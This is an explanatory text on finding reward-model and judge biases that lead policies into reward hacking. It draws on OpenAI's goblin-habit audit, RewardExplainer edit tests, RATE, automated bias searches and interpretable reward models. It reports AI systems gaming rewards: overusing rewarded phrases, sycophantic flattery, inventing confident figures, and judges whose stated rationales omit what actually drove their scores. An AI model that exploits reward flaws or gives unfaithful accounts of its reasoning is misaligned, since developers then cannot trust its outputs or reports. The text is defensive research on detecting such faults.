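The detection agent found the hacking in all six runs without rationales, but this doesn't show that rationales are useless for detection. CHERRL's main judge grades responses only against the rubric, and the bias comes from a bonus that a separate judge awards. If a response meets the rubric's criteria and ends with "feel free to ask", even a perfectly faithful rationale from the main judge would cover only the criteria, not the ending. Logging the bonus judge's rationales would make the test too easy, because that judge looks only for the rewarded feature.

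A fair test needs the fault to be inside the judge that grades the rubric. I would train that judge to output a single score, equal to the clean score plus the bonus for self-praise, without rewarding anything it writes in its rationales. It would then overrate self-praise but could still explain its scores in any way. Instructing the judge to favour self-praise would be simpler, but it might then cite the instruction in its rationales, which a judge with a natural bias couldn't do.

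The original judge could supply the clean scores for dating the start, as long as its scores are kept out of the reward. The dates would be less exact than CHERRL's because two judges also disagree for reasons unrelated to the planted bias, which affects the exploitation rate too. Researchers could then give the same detection agent each log with and without rationales, and compare its dates, diagnoses and false alarms over several runs, some with an unbiased judge. A third version of each log could contain rationales by the original judge. If these helped as much as the biased judge's rationales, the benefit would come from having a second description of each response rather than from insight into the biased judge.

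A fairer test of rationales would be one in which the judge is made to accept responses that meet only half of a compound criterion. Rationales have more to add there, because the missing half leaves no phrase or format to count. CHERRL's shortcuts leave visible traces in the response, which favours searching the responses alone. The judges that Lyu and colleagues used already have faults, and known answers to the maths problems would make the start of hacking easy to date. But one of those judges accepted "{" as correct on 63% of problems, and a rationale would add little because anyone who reads that response can see what is wrong with it.

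## How OpenAI traced the goblin habit to one reward signal

The CHERRL researchers knew which feature earned the bonus because they had chosen it. Developers of a commercial model don't know in advance which feature is being wrongly rewarded, and their reward may combine several signals, any of which could be at fault. OpenAI faced this problem when ChatGPT began to fill its metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to teach the model one optional personality.

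### From complaints to a personality

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked staff to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

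A few months later, users and staff noticed far more creatures in GPT-5.4. A second analysis found them concentrated in conversations with "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Its system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) asked for a playful mentor who undercuts pretension "through playful use of language". Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Per response, that is about 78 times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT:

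$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

This narrowed the search but did not establish a cause. The system prompt alone could explain some of the creature mentions, and people who choose a nerdy personality may ask about fantasy games more often. But the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training the model to follow personality instructions was amplifying it.

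### Comparing responses to the same task

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning rates each response using weighted reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. If a training run stores these ratings separately, developers can check whether each signal favors a particular kind of response.

With help from Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI took responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and compared them with responses to the same task that contained neither. The post gives no formula, but a natural measure for signal $k$ over $T$ tasks is the average difference in score, or uplift:

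$$u_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\bar r_{k,t}^{\,\text{with}} - \bar r_{k,t}^{\,\text{without}}\right)$$

Here $\bar r_{k,t}^{\,\text{with}}$ is the average score that signal $k$ gives to responses to task $t$ that contain a creature word, and $\bar r_{k,t}^{\,\text{without}}$ is the average for those that don't. The scores in this example are invented, and each cell lists the score with a creature word, then the score without one.

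| Task | Correctness | Helpfulness | Nerdy style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain recursion | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.7 / 0.8 | 0.9 / 0.6 |
| Fix a login bug | 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.8 / 0.7 | 0.8 / 0.5 |
| Plan a garden | 0.7 / 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.7 / 0.8 |
| Summarise a contract | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.8 / 0.4 |
| **Uplift** | **0.000** | **−0.025** | **+0.225** |

Only the Nerdy signal scores responses with creatures clearly higher overall, even though it scores the plain response about the garden higher. If correctness and helpfulness each make up 45% of the total reward and Nerdy style makes up 10%, the creatures raise the total by about 0.011, which a developer could easily dismiss as noise. Over many training steps, even a small consistent preference can still teach the policy a habit.

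Comparing responses to the same task also matters because creature words may turn up mostly in answers to fiction prompts. If those answers score well anyway, an overall comparison would show an uplift even for a reward that ignores the words. The paired comparison removes this effect, along with any difference between the questions that Nerdy users and other users ask. It also resembles GRPO's comparison within each group.

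In the real audit, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. It gave responses with creature words a positive uplift in 76.2% of the datasets. The post doesn't give the number of datasets, but it must be at least 21, the smallest number that can produce that percentage (16 of 21). If there were 21, a reward unaffected by the words would favour them in 16 or more datasets about 1.3% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence if OpenAI chose this signal in advance, but weaker if it searched through dozens of signals for the most suspicious one. The percentage also counts a tiny uplift the same as a huge one, and the post gives no comparable figures for the other signals.

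The comparison also doesn't show that the words themselves earned the reward. Responses that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary noun and rescoring the response would separate the two explanations. The policy would learn the word in either case, because training reinforces every token of a well-rewarded response. But if the reward favoured playfulness in general, penalising goblins might only lead the policy to learn a different verbal tic.

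### Where the suspicion came from

The audit depended on stored responses, separate scores from each reward signal and a word to look for. A log can supply the responses and scores, but people found the word. Users noticed the overfamiliar tone, a researcher noticed the creatures, and users and staff noticed the creatures again in GPT-5.4. The initial list was still incomplete, and a later search of GPT-5.5's training data identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words too. Most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

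A program could instead run the paired comparison on every word in the responses. But if it tested 10,000 words at the usual 5% threshold, about 500 would appear significant by chance, and many of the rest would be harmless features of a playful style. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes tools for a similar job. SURF searches for unintended behaviour in a finished model, and TURF traces that behaviour to particular post-training data. Such a search could identify a behaviour to investigate, but a developer would still have to check whether a reward signal favoured it.

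*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how a team at OpenAI accidentally trained an early GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. The policy learned to steer its text toward wedding parties whatever the prompt, though the tests used only prompts from fiction. That habit was obvious, and its cause was easy to trace because there was only one reward. The goblin habit was harder to notice because a single "little goblin" could be charming, and it took several model releases to become obvious.

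Developers also have to take human suspicions seriously. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. Some expert testers had said beforehand that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because its evaluations and user trials looked good. The company began withdrawing it three days later. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

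A paired comparison might have shown that the thumbs-up signal gave flattering responses higher scores. That alone would not have been decisive, because a bias in one signal does little harm while another signal outweighs it. Developers therefore need the weighted total to tell whether training favours a feature, and the separate scores to tell which signal is responsible.

### How the habit spread

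Training applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy system prompt was present, yet the creatures also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked mention rates over training with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt had gone from 2% to 8%, a rate of 0.05% without it would have reached about 0.2%. OpenAI interprets this as transfer from the Nerdy training. A shared cause, such as creature words in other training data, could also have raised both rates, and the company does not report a run without the Nerdy reward that would rule this out.

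Figures from real conversations vary more. Citing OpenAI's chart, PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports these changes in goblin mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient and Professional | Fell |

Mentions grew about 40-fold under Nerdy but only 1.6-fold under the default personality. This is hard to reconcile with nearly equal relative growth, although training samples differ from live conversations and the two comparisons have different starting points. The order of the personalities suggests that the habit spread most easily to other informal styles, while instructions to be efficient or professional may have suppressed it.

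OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses contain a tic, so the model produces the tic more often. Developers then use some of the model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model learns the tic again from them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. A habit can therefore outlast the reward that created it and appear in settings where that reward never applied.

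Experiments with small models suggest that the system prompt used in training strongly affects how far a habit spreads to other prompts. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) recreated the goblin habit by fine-tuning on examples that always included the word "Goblin". They trained a separate copy of each model under each of 15 system prompts, then tested it under others. The habit spread widely when models learned it under "You are a helpful assistant", but under some other training prompts it was mostly confined to the prompt used in training.

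To explain the difference, the researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its usual state before fine-tuning. They did this for goblins and three other behaviours, in 120 fine-tuned models. The farther a prompt moved the model from its usual state, the more the behaviour was confined to that prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

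Goblin mentions were mostly confined to a playful prompt, the closest match to Nerdy, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under the other prompts. When Zhao and colleagues first trained the model to respond to unrelated web text under the playful prompt as it would by default, the gap fell to 51.3 points. If ChatGPT behaves similarly, direct transfer from the Nerdy prompt may have been fairly weak, and the reuse of responses as training examples may have caused much of the spread. But these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on small models, while the original habit began in reinforcement learning on a much larger one.

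### Removing the creatures

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 then fell. It also removed the reward signal that favoured the creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had.

For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction never to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. PC Gamer called this a "band aid solution". An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports the criticism by showing that an instruction can suppress a trained habit without removing it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, then added a system prompt telling it to refuse them. The fine-tuned model still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model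 accepted none under the same prompt.

Preventing the spread during training would be better. The same researchers added a training penalty for changing how the model behaves under a chosen reference persona. In their reinforcement learning tests, the penalty cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, and kept the gains in accuracy. They did not report using it on a reward for style.

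OpenAI says the goblin investigation also produced new tools for auditing model behaviour, but its post does not describe them. The company appears not to have published a fuller account by early December 2026.

### Whether rationales would have helped

OpenAI does not say whether a scalar or a generative reward model produced the Nerdy reward, and its account mentions no rationales. A scalar model would not have written any, but rationales from a generative model might have given investigators the suspicion that the paired comparison did not provide.

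The rationales of a judge asked to reward playful language would often have to identify what was playful. Suppose 5% of the responses trained under the Nerdy prompt mentioned a creature, and the judge's rationale named it in half of those cases. A reader would then need about 120 randomly chosen rationales for a 95% chance of seeing at least one creature, and about 250 for the same chance of seeing at least three. Three mentions of goblins in rationales for answers about unrelated subjects might be enough to make someone search for the word.

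Even a vague rationale could have been useful. If the judge had repeatedly praised "playful language" without giving examples, a developer could have listed the words that were unusually common in the praised responses, and might have found "goblin" near the top before any user complained.

But the reward was supposed to favour playful language, so a rationale that praised it would have looked correct. The judge's rationales might never have mentioned the creatures, just as GPT-4o's never mentioned the date labels that changed its verdicts. The fault was in the repetition, as with "feel free to ask" in CHERRL, and a judge that reads one response at a time can't detect that the same metaphor has appeared in thousands of others. Each high score could have been reasonable on its own, in which case a reference judge might have agreed with all of them.

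The log would have been more useful if the judge had been required to quote the phrase it credited as playful. A program could then have counted the words in those phrases and shown that mentions of goblins kept receiving credit. This would have worked only if the judge quoted the creatures, but the judge would not have needed to flag them as a problem.

However, earlier evidence might not have led to an earlier fix. OpenAI knew in November that goblin mentions had risen by 175%, but it investigated the cause only after the habit grew much worse in GPT-5.4. Rationales could have pointed to the Nerdy reward sooner, but someone would still have had to decide that a few extra mentions of goblins were worth investigating.

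## Explaining a scalar reward model by editing responses

The goblin audit compared responses that already differed in many ways. A developer can isolate one feature more closely by changing only that feature in a response and checking whether the scalar reward model's score changes.

### Adding a feature and taking it away

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) automated these experiments. The system takes two responses to the same prompt, each scored by the reward model under study, called the target. A separate language model, the explainer, reads both responses and proposes reasons for the difference in score. Each reason describes one behaviour, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity." The system then tests each reason in three steps.

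1. A language model checks that the behaviour is clearly present in the higher-scored response and absent or much weaker in the lower-scored one. It also copies out the phrases that show the behaviour. If both responses show it equally, the system drops the reason.
2. A rewriting model adds the behaviour to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one. Its instructions are to change as little else as possible and not to fix mistakes.
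3. The target scores both edited responses. The reason passes if the addition raised the score and the removal lowered it.

Testing both the addition and the removal of a feature guards against side effects of the editing. If the rewriting model tidies the prose whenever it edits, scores may rise regardless of the feature. An irrelevant reason would then pass the addition test but fail the removal test, because tidying would raise the score there too.

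Suppose a scalar reward model scores two answers to the question about treating a headache at home (the scores here are invented). The first answer opens with sympathy and gives its advice in numbered steps, but omits the maximum dose of paracetamol. It scores 2.4. The second is plain but states the maximum dose, and it scores 1.1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 1.3 gives the first answer a 79% chance of being preferred.

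| Proposed reason | Lower-scored answer after addition | Higher-scored answer after removal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with sympathy | 1.1 → 1.9 | 2.4 → 1.8 | Passes both tests |
| Numbers its steps | 1.1 → 1.3 | 2.4 → 2.5 | Fails the removal test |
| Recommends paracetamol | Not edited | Not edited | Dropped, because both answers do this |

Adding a sympathetic sentence to the plain answer reduces the other answer's predicted chance of winning from 79% to 62%. The test can't show whether sympathy deserves that much credit, so a developer still has to decide, perhaps by checking which answer people prefer.

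One published example shows an obvious fault in the reward model. The prompt asks for the solution to $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, which is $v = -1$. The target, RM-Mistral-7B, gave 4.8 to a response that worked through several steps to the wrong answer, 24, and 2.4 to a response that only gave another wrong answer, 4. The proposed reason was that the first response explained its solution step by step, and this reason passed both tests. Removing the steps lowered that response's score by 3.6. The steps contained the error, so the reward model was giving credit for the appearance of a method.

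### Training the explainer on test results

The explainer first learned to imitate reasons that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 response pairs. It then proposed reasons for another 4,000 pairs, and the system tested them. He and colleagues used the results for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred outputs, in this case the reasons that passed both tests, over rejected ones. The target reward model stayed unchanged throughout.

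The table gives results for one target, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, on 300 new pairs with three reasons per pair. Contrastive Explanations is a 2024 method that chooses reasons from a fixed list of attributes, such as clarity and correctness. The trained explainer, built from Qwen3-4B, is the best of three.

| Source of the reasons | Passed the addition test | Passed the removal test | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
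| Contrastive Explanations | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| Explainer after imitation only | 45% | 42% | 32% |
| Explainer after imitation and DPO | 65% | 59% | 48% |

With imitation alone, the explainer did slightly worse than GPT-4o, so the improvement came from the test results. For the other two targets, the best of the trained explainers passed both tests 41% and 45% of the time, compared with 35% and 38% for GPT-4o.

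These rates should be compared with a chance baseline, because almost any edit will move the score a little and any movement in the expected direction counts as a pass. If an irrelevant edit is equally likely to raise or lower the score, and the effects of the two edits are independent, a quarter of irrelevant reasons will pass both tests. Contrastive Explanations falls below this baseline, probably because the reasons dropped in the first step count as failures.

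This makes it harder to tell what the explainer learned. Let $a$ and $r$ be the pass rates for addition and removal, $b$ the rate for both, and $v$ the share of reasons that reach the tests. If passing one test is independent of passing the other for those reasons, then

$$\frac{b}{v} = \frac{a}{v}\cdot\frac{r}{v}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \frac{ar}{b}.$$

By this estimate, 37% of the reasons from Contrastive Explanations reached the tests, compared with 56% from GPT-4o and 79% from the trained explainer. Of those, 57%, 64% and 61%, respectively, passed both tests. Training may therefore have taught the explainer mainly to describe real differences between the responses, and much less about which differences matter to the reward model. The estimate is rough because it assumes the two tests are independent, whereas a reason that really matters should tend to pass both.

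### Six candidate biases and an attempted repair

To look for biases, He and colleagues took 50 response pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept a reason only if it passed both tests and the reward model had preferred the response that people rejected. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered these reasons into six candidate biases. The paper illustrates each bias with a question about a model's expected accuracy, to which the original answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

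| Candidate bias | What the edited answer does |
|---|---|
| Padding | Repeats in other words that accuracy will stay near 70% |
| Prestigious style | Says "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" |
| Repeating the user's context | Mentions the earlier accuracy of 68% before answering |
| Broader scope | Brings up precision and recall, which the user didn't ask about |
| Decisive wording | Says "should expect" instead of "can expect" |
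| Precise uncertainty | Claims "roughly 80–90% confidence" in the estimate |

The claim of 80–90% confidence is the most worrying, because nothing in the prompt supports those figures. A policy could learn to invent such numbers to appear careful. Repeating the user's context seems less harmful and may sometimes help.

A sample of fifty pairs can reveal common biases but will miss many rare ones. It has a 92% chance of including at least one pair affected by a bias that occurs in 5% of pairs, but only a 39% chance for a bias that occurs in 1%. The chance of detecting either bias is lower still, because the explainer must also propose the right reason and the reward model must have disagreed with people on an affected pair.

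The team then tried to remove the biases. They used GPT-4o to take a response that people had rejected and add a feature the reward model was biased toward, and they left the preferred response unchanged. They trained the reward model on 775 of these pairs to teach it to choose the better response despite the added feature, and mixed in 775 ordinary preference pairs. They trained a comparison model on 1,550 ordinary pairs.

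| Test of RM-Mistral-7B | Before retraining | Ordinary pairs only | Half targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| JudgeBench (general ability) | 63.5 | 61.6 | 62.2 |

Ordinary pairs alone produced 6.0 of the 8.5 points gained on RewardHackBench. The targeted pairs mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, where ordinary pairs alone gained 1.1 points and the targeted pairs added 4.4. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, which started from a higher score, gained only 1.0 point on RewardHackBench, 0.4 of it from the targeted pairs.

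It is also unclear whether the repair worked by removing the six biases. Padding and prestigious wording seem closest to RewardHackBench's categories for surface features and style, but the model with targeted pairs scored slightly lower on both than the one with only ordinary pairs. It scored higher on faulty reasoning, flattery and off-topic content. All three benchmarks test the reward model itself, so they don't show whether a policy trained with the repaired version would behave better.

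Correcting one bias can also create another. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that several newer reward models, trained on data curated to remove a preference for long answers, penalise length instead. These models sometimes prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues more generally that correcting a single bias redirects training pressure elsewhere. After retraining, a developer should therefore search for new biases as well as retest the known ones.

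### When an edit changes more than intended

Rewriting a response can change something other than the feature under test, as one of the published *RewardExplainer* edits shows. The prompt is "Why are waves always on land?", and the proposed reason for the score difference is that the higher-scored response invites the user to specify the type of wave. The lower-scored response ended with an irrelevant question about whether the moon has water waves. The rewriting model replaced that question with one about which waves the user meant, and the score rose from −4.2 to −1.7.

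The rise could have come from adding the new question or from removing the irrelevant one. Removing the new question from the higher-scored response lowered the score by only 0.3, which suggests that much of the rise came from removing the irrelevant one.

Quality ratings may not catch this problem. In a test of 50 response pairs, GPT-5-mini, which had also made the system's edits, gave them average scores above 9 out of 10 for changing only what was necessary. GPT-4.1-mini gave similar ratings. But even a small unintended change can matter if the reward model is sensitive to it.

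In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed a partial remedy. They noticed that GPT-4o almost always corrects typos when it rewrites a response, whatever else it is asked to change. To measure such side effects, they had responses rewritten to reverse their sentiment, then rewritten again to restore it. If only sentiment had changed, the reward scores should have returned to their original distribution, but they shifted.

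Their solution is to compare two rewritten versions instead of comparing the original with a rewrite. For a response without the feature, let $y_{+}$ be the version with the feature added and $y_{+-}$ the version after a second rewrite has removed it again. The estimated effect is

$$\delta = R(y_{+}) - R(y_{+-}),$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score. Both versions have been through the rewriting model, so both should have their typos corrected.

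In the headache example, suppose the edit that added sympathy also fixed a typo, and the score rose from 1.1 to 1.9. A second rewrite removes the sympathy but keeps the typo fix, and the score falls to 1.5. Sympathy then accounts for only 0.4 of the 0.8 increase, and the typo fix accounts for the rest.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives unbiased estimates under two assumptions. The side effects must not depend on whether the rewrite adds or removes the feature, and their effect on the score must simply add to the feature's. Length often violates the first assumption. Adding a sympathetic sentence lengthens a response and removing it shortens the response, so a reward model whose score depends only on length would appear to reward sympathy. It would also pass both of the *RewardExplainer* tests. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length as a control would help distinguish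 the effect of length from that of sympathy.

### Searching for biases that nobody has named

*RewardExplainer* explains the difference between two existing responses. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) instead searches for biases across many responses. A language model reads the responses with their scores and proposes features that the reward model may favour. Other models edit responses to add each feature. The researchers check whether the reward model prefers the edited version while Claude Sonnet 4.5, the reference judge, prefers the original. A language model then proposes variations on the most promising features for the next round.

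They applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The search produced 17 candidate biases in 7 of 20 topics, and 10 held up on new prompts for both the reward model and the judge. The strangest was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about politics. The search began with "minor spelling or typographical errors", which lowered the reward model's score, then moved on to repeated words, extra spacing and finally triple spaces. On the batch of prompts used for that step, triple spaces raised the score by an average of 0.41, while Claude preferred the spaced version only 3% of the time.

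None of the ordinary responses checked for triple spaces contained them, so reading those responses or comparing them in pairs would not have revealed this fault. Their absence also makes the fault less urgent because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a policy may never learn a bias if it rarely writes the kind of text the reward model favours. Their search also found a preference for invented details about fictitious events, and policies are much more likely to produce such details.

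The instructions given to a model that proposes features can limit what it suggests. Wang and colleagues did not tell their model that it was looking for faults in a reward model, because it might then have suggested only well-known ones. The *RewardExplainer* prompt, by contrast, lists unnecessary length, redundancy, prestige language and confidence among the possible shortcuts. Three of the six candidate biases in *RewardExplainer* closely match that list, so they are weaker evidence that the method can find unsuspected faults.

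For very short responses, a developer can test every possibility. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models based on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those based on Gemma have about 256,000. One model scored "blacks" almost as low as "killers". The researchers suggest that training against harmful content may have taught reward models to give low scores to words for certain groups of people. Developers can use this method without first guessing what a model rewards, but one-word answers can't reveal a preference for padding or false claims of success.

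A fixed test can measure a bias that is already known. Fein and colleagues added phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers and found that the accuracy of five strong reward models fell by an average of 22.6%. Policies trained with such models may learn to sound certain when they are not.

### Reading the reward model's internal features

Developers with access to a reward model's weights can also examine how it computes a score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one whose score is a weighted sum of features,

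$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the response and $w_i$ is its fixed weight. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, as in the Diplomacy study described earlier, and fewer than 200 of the tens of thousands available are active for any response. The model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1, so this design need not make a reward model less accurate.

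The formula shows exactly how much each feature adds to the score, but GPT-4o wrote the feature descriptions, and they can be misleading. For example, it labelled one positively weighted feature "Ethical considerations", but the printed examples of text that activates the feature include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A developer who read only the label might not notice that the feature rewards the kind of stock ending that policies learned to overuse in CHERRL.

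Researchers can also switch off features inside a reward model. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 500 pairs of responses that differed only in formatting to find features that respond to Markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold text. Switching off ten of these features raised the accuracy of six reward models on the hardest part of RM-Bench by an average of 7.3 points, without retraining.

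A feature or component that seems to contribute a lot to the score may not matter to the result. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) ranked the components of two reward models by their apparent contribution, then swapped each component's activity between a preferred and a rejected response and measured how much the score changed. For a Skywork reward model, the rankings by apparent contribution and by score change had an average correlation of −0.26. This result comes from one response pair for each of three qualities, but it is a good reason to confirm internal explanations with interventions.

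### Edits and stored rationales compared

| | Edit tests on a scalar reward model | Stored rationales from a generative judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per example | About ten language model calls to test three reasons for one pair | Little extra if the judge already writes rationales |
| Unsuspected faults | Found only if someone or something proposes the right feature | Visible if the judge happens to mention them |
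| Evidence of cause | Direct, if the edit changes only the intended feature | Weak, because the judge may leave out the real cause |
| Use during a run | Possible on samples, and before the run begins | Available with every grade |

Of the ten calls for each pair, one proposes three reasons. Each reason then takes three more calls, one to check it and two to edit the responses. Testing 300 pairs would take about 3,000 calls. Training an explainer takes many more. If each of its four attempts per pair gave three different reasons, testing them for 4,000 pairs would take about 144,000 calls. The training itself would take roughly three and a half hours on one GPU. Once trained, the explainer can propose reasons for a new pair in a single call, but about half of those reasons would fail if tested.

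By comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues graded about a million responses in each of their medical runs. Replacing a scalar reward model with a generative judge only to obtain explanations would therefore take far more compute than running a few hundred edit tests. But if a developer's judge already writes rationales, storing them takes almost no extra resources. The running time of internal methods varies widely. Nadaf reports about 10 seconds per pair to estimate each component's contribution, but about 30 minutes to test all the components by swapping their activity.

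Rationales are better for finding unsuspected faults because a judge can mention anything it notices, including content nobody thought to test. But a judge can also omit what influences it. GPT-4o, for example, had a cue acknowledgment rate of zero for date labels, even though swapping the labels showed that they influenced it. That swap was itself a simple edit test, with hardly any risk of accidentally changing anything else.

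A scalar reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains, so a developer can test it for biases before the run starts. The results may become less useful as the policy's writing changes, so it makes sense to repeat the tests on responses from later checkpoints. A GRPO group of 16 responses already contains 120 scored pairs that these tests can draw on. An explainer trained on ordinary preference data may still miss an exploit that appears only late in training.

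### Testing a judge's stated reasons

Developers can use the same edits to check a generative judge's written rationales. In the earlier rubric example, whose results are invented, the judge wrongly gave response A credit and cited the sentence "Do not exceed the recommended dose." A developer can delete that sentence from response A, add it to response B, which received no credit, and have the judge grade every version repeatedly to account for random noise.

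| Version | Times credited in 20 gradings |
|---|---|
| Response A as written | 19 |
| Response A without the sentence | 2 |
| Response B as written | 1 |
| Response B with the sentence | 17 |

This pattern would be strong evidence that the sentence caused the wrong credit and that the rationale was faithful. If response A kept its credit without the sentence, the developer should test other features, such as its confident tone. The stated reason might still be partly true, because either the sentence or the tone may be enough for the judge to give credit. To check, the developer can remove both together and then each separately.

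The methods also complement each other, because rationales from the judge's actual grading suggest which features it rewards, and edits show which of those features affect the score. A developer could reduce the rationales to topic-free sentences, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, and select the 20 most common reasons for giving credit. Testing each reason with ten additions and ten removals would take 400 edits, which is manageable even for a log with 26 million rationales. The developer should also test features that the rationales never mention, such as length, tone and dates.
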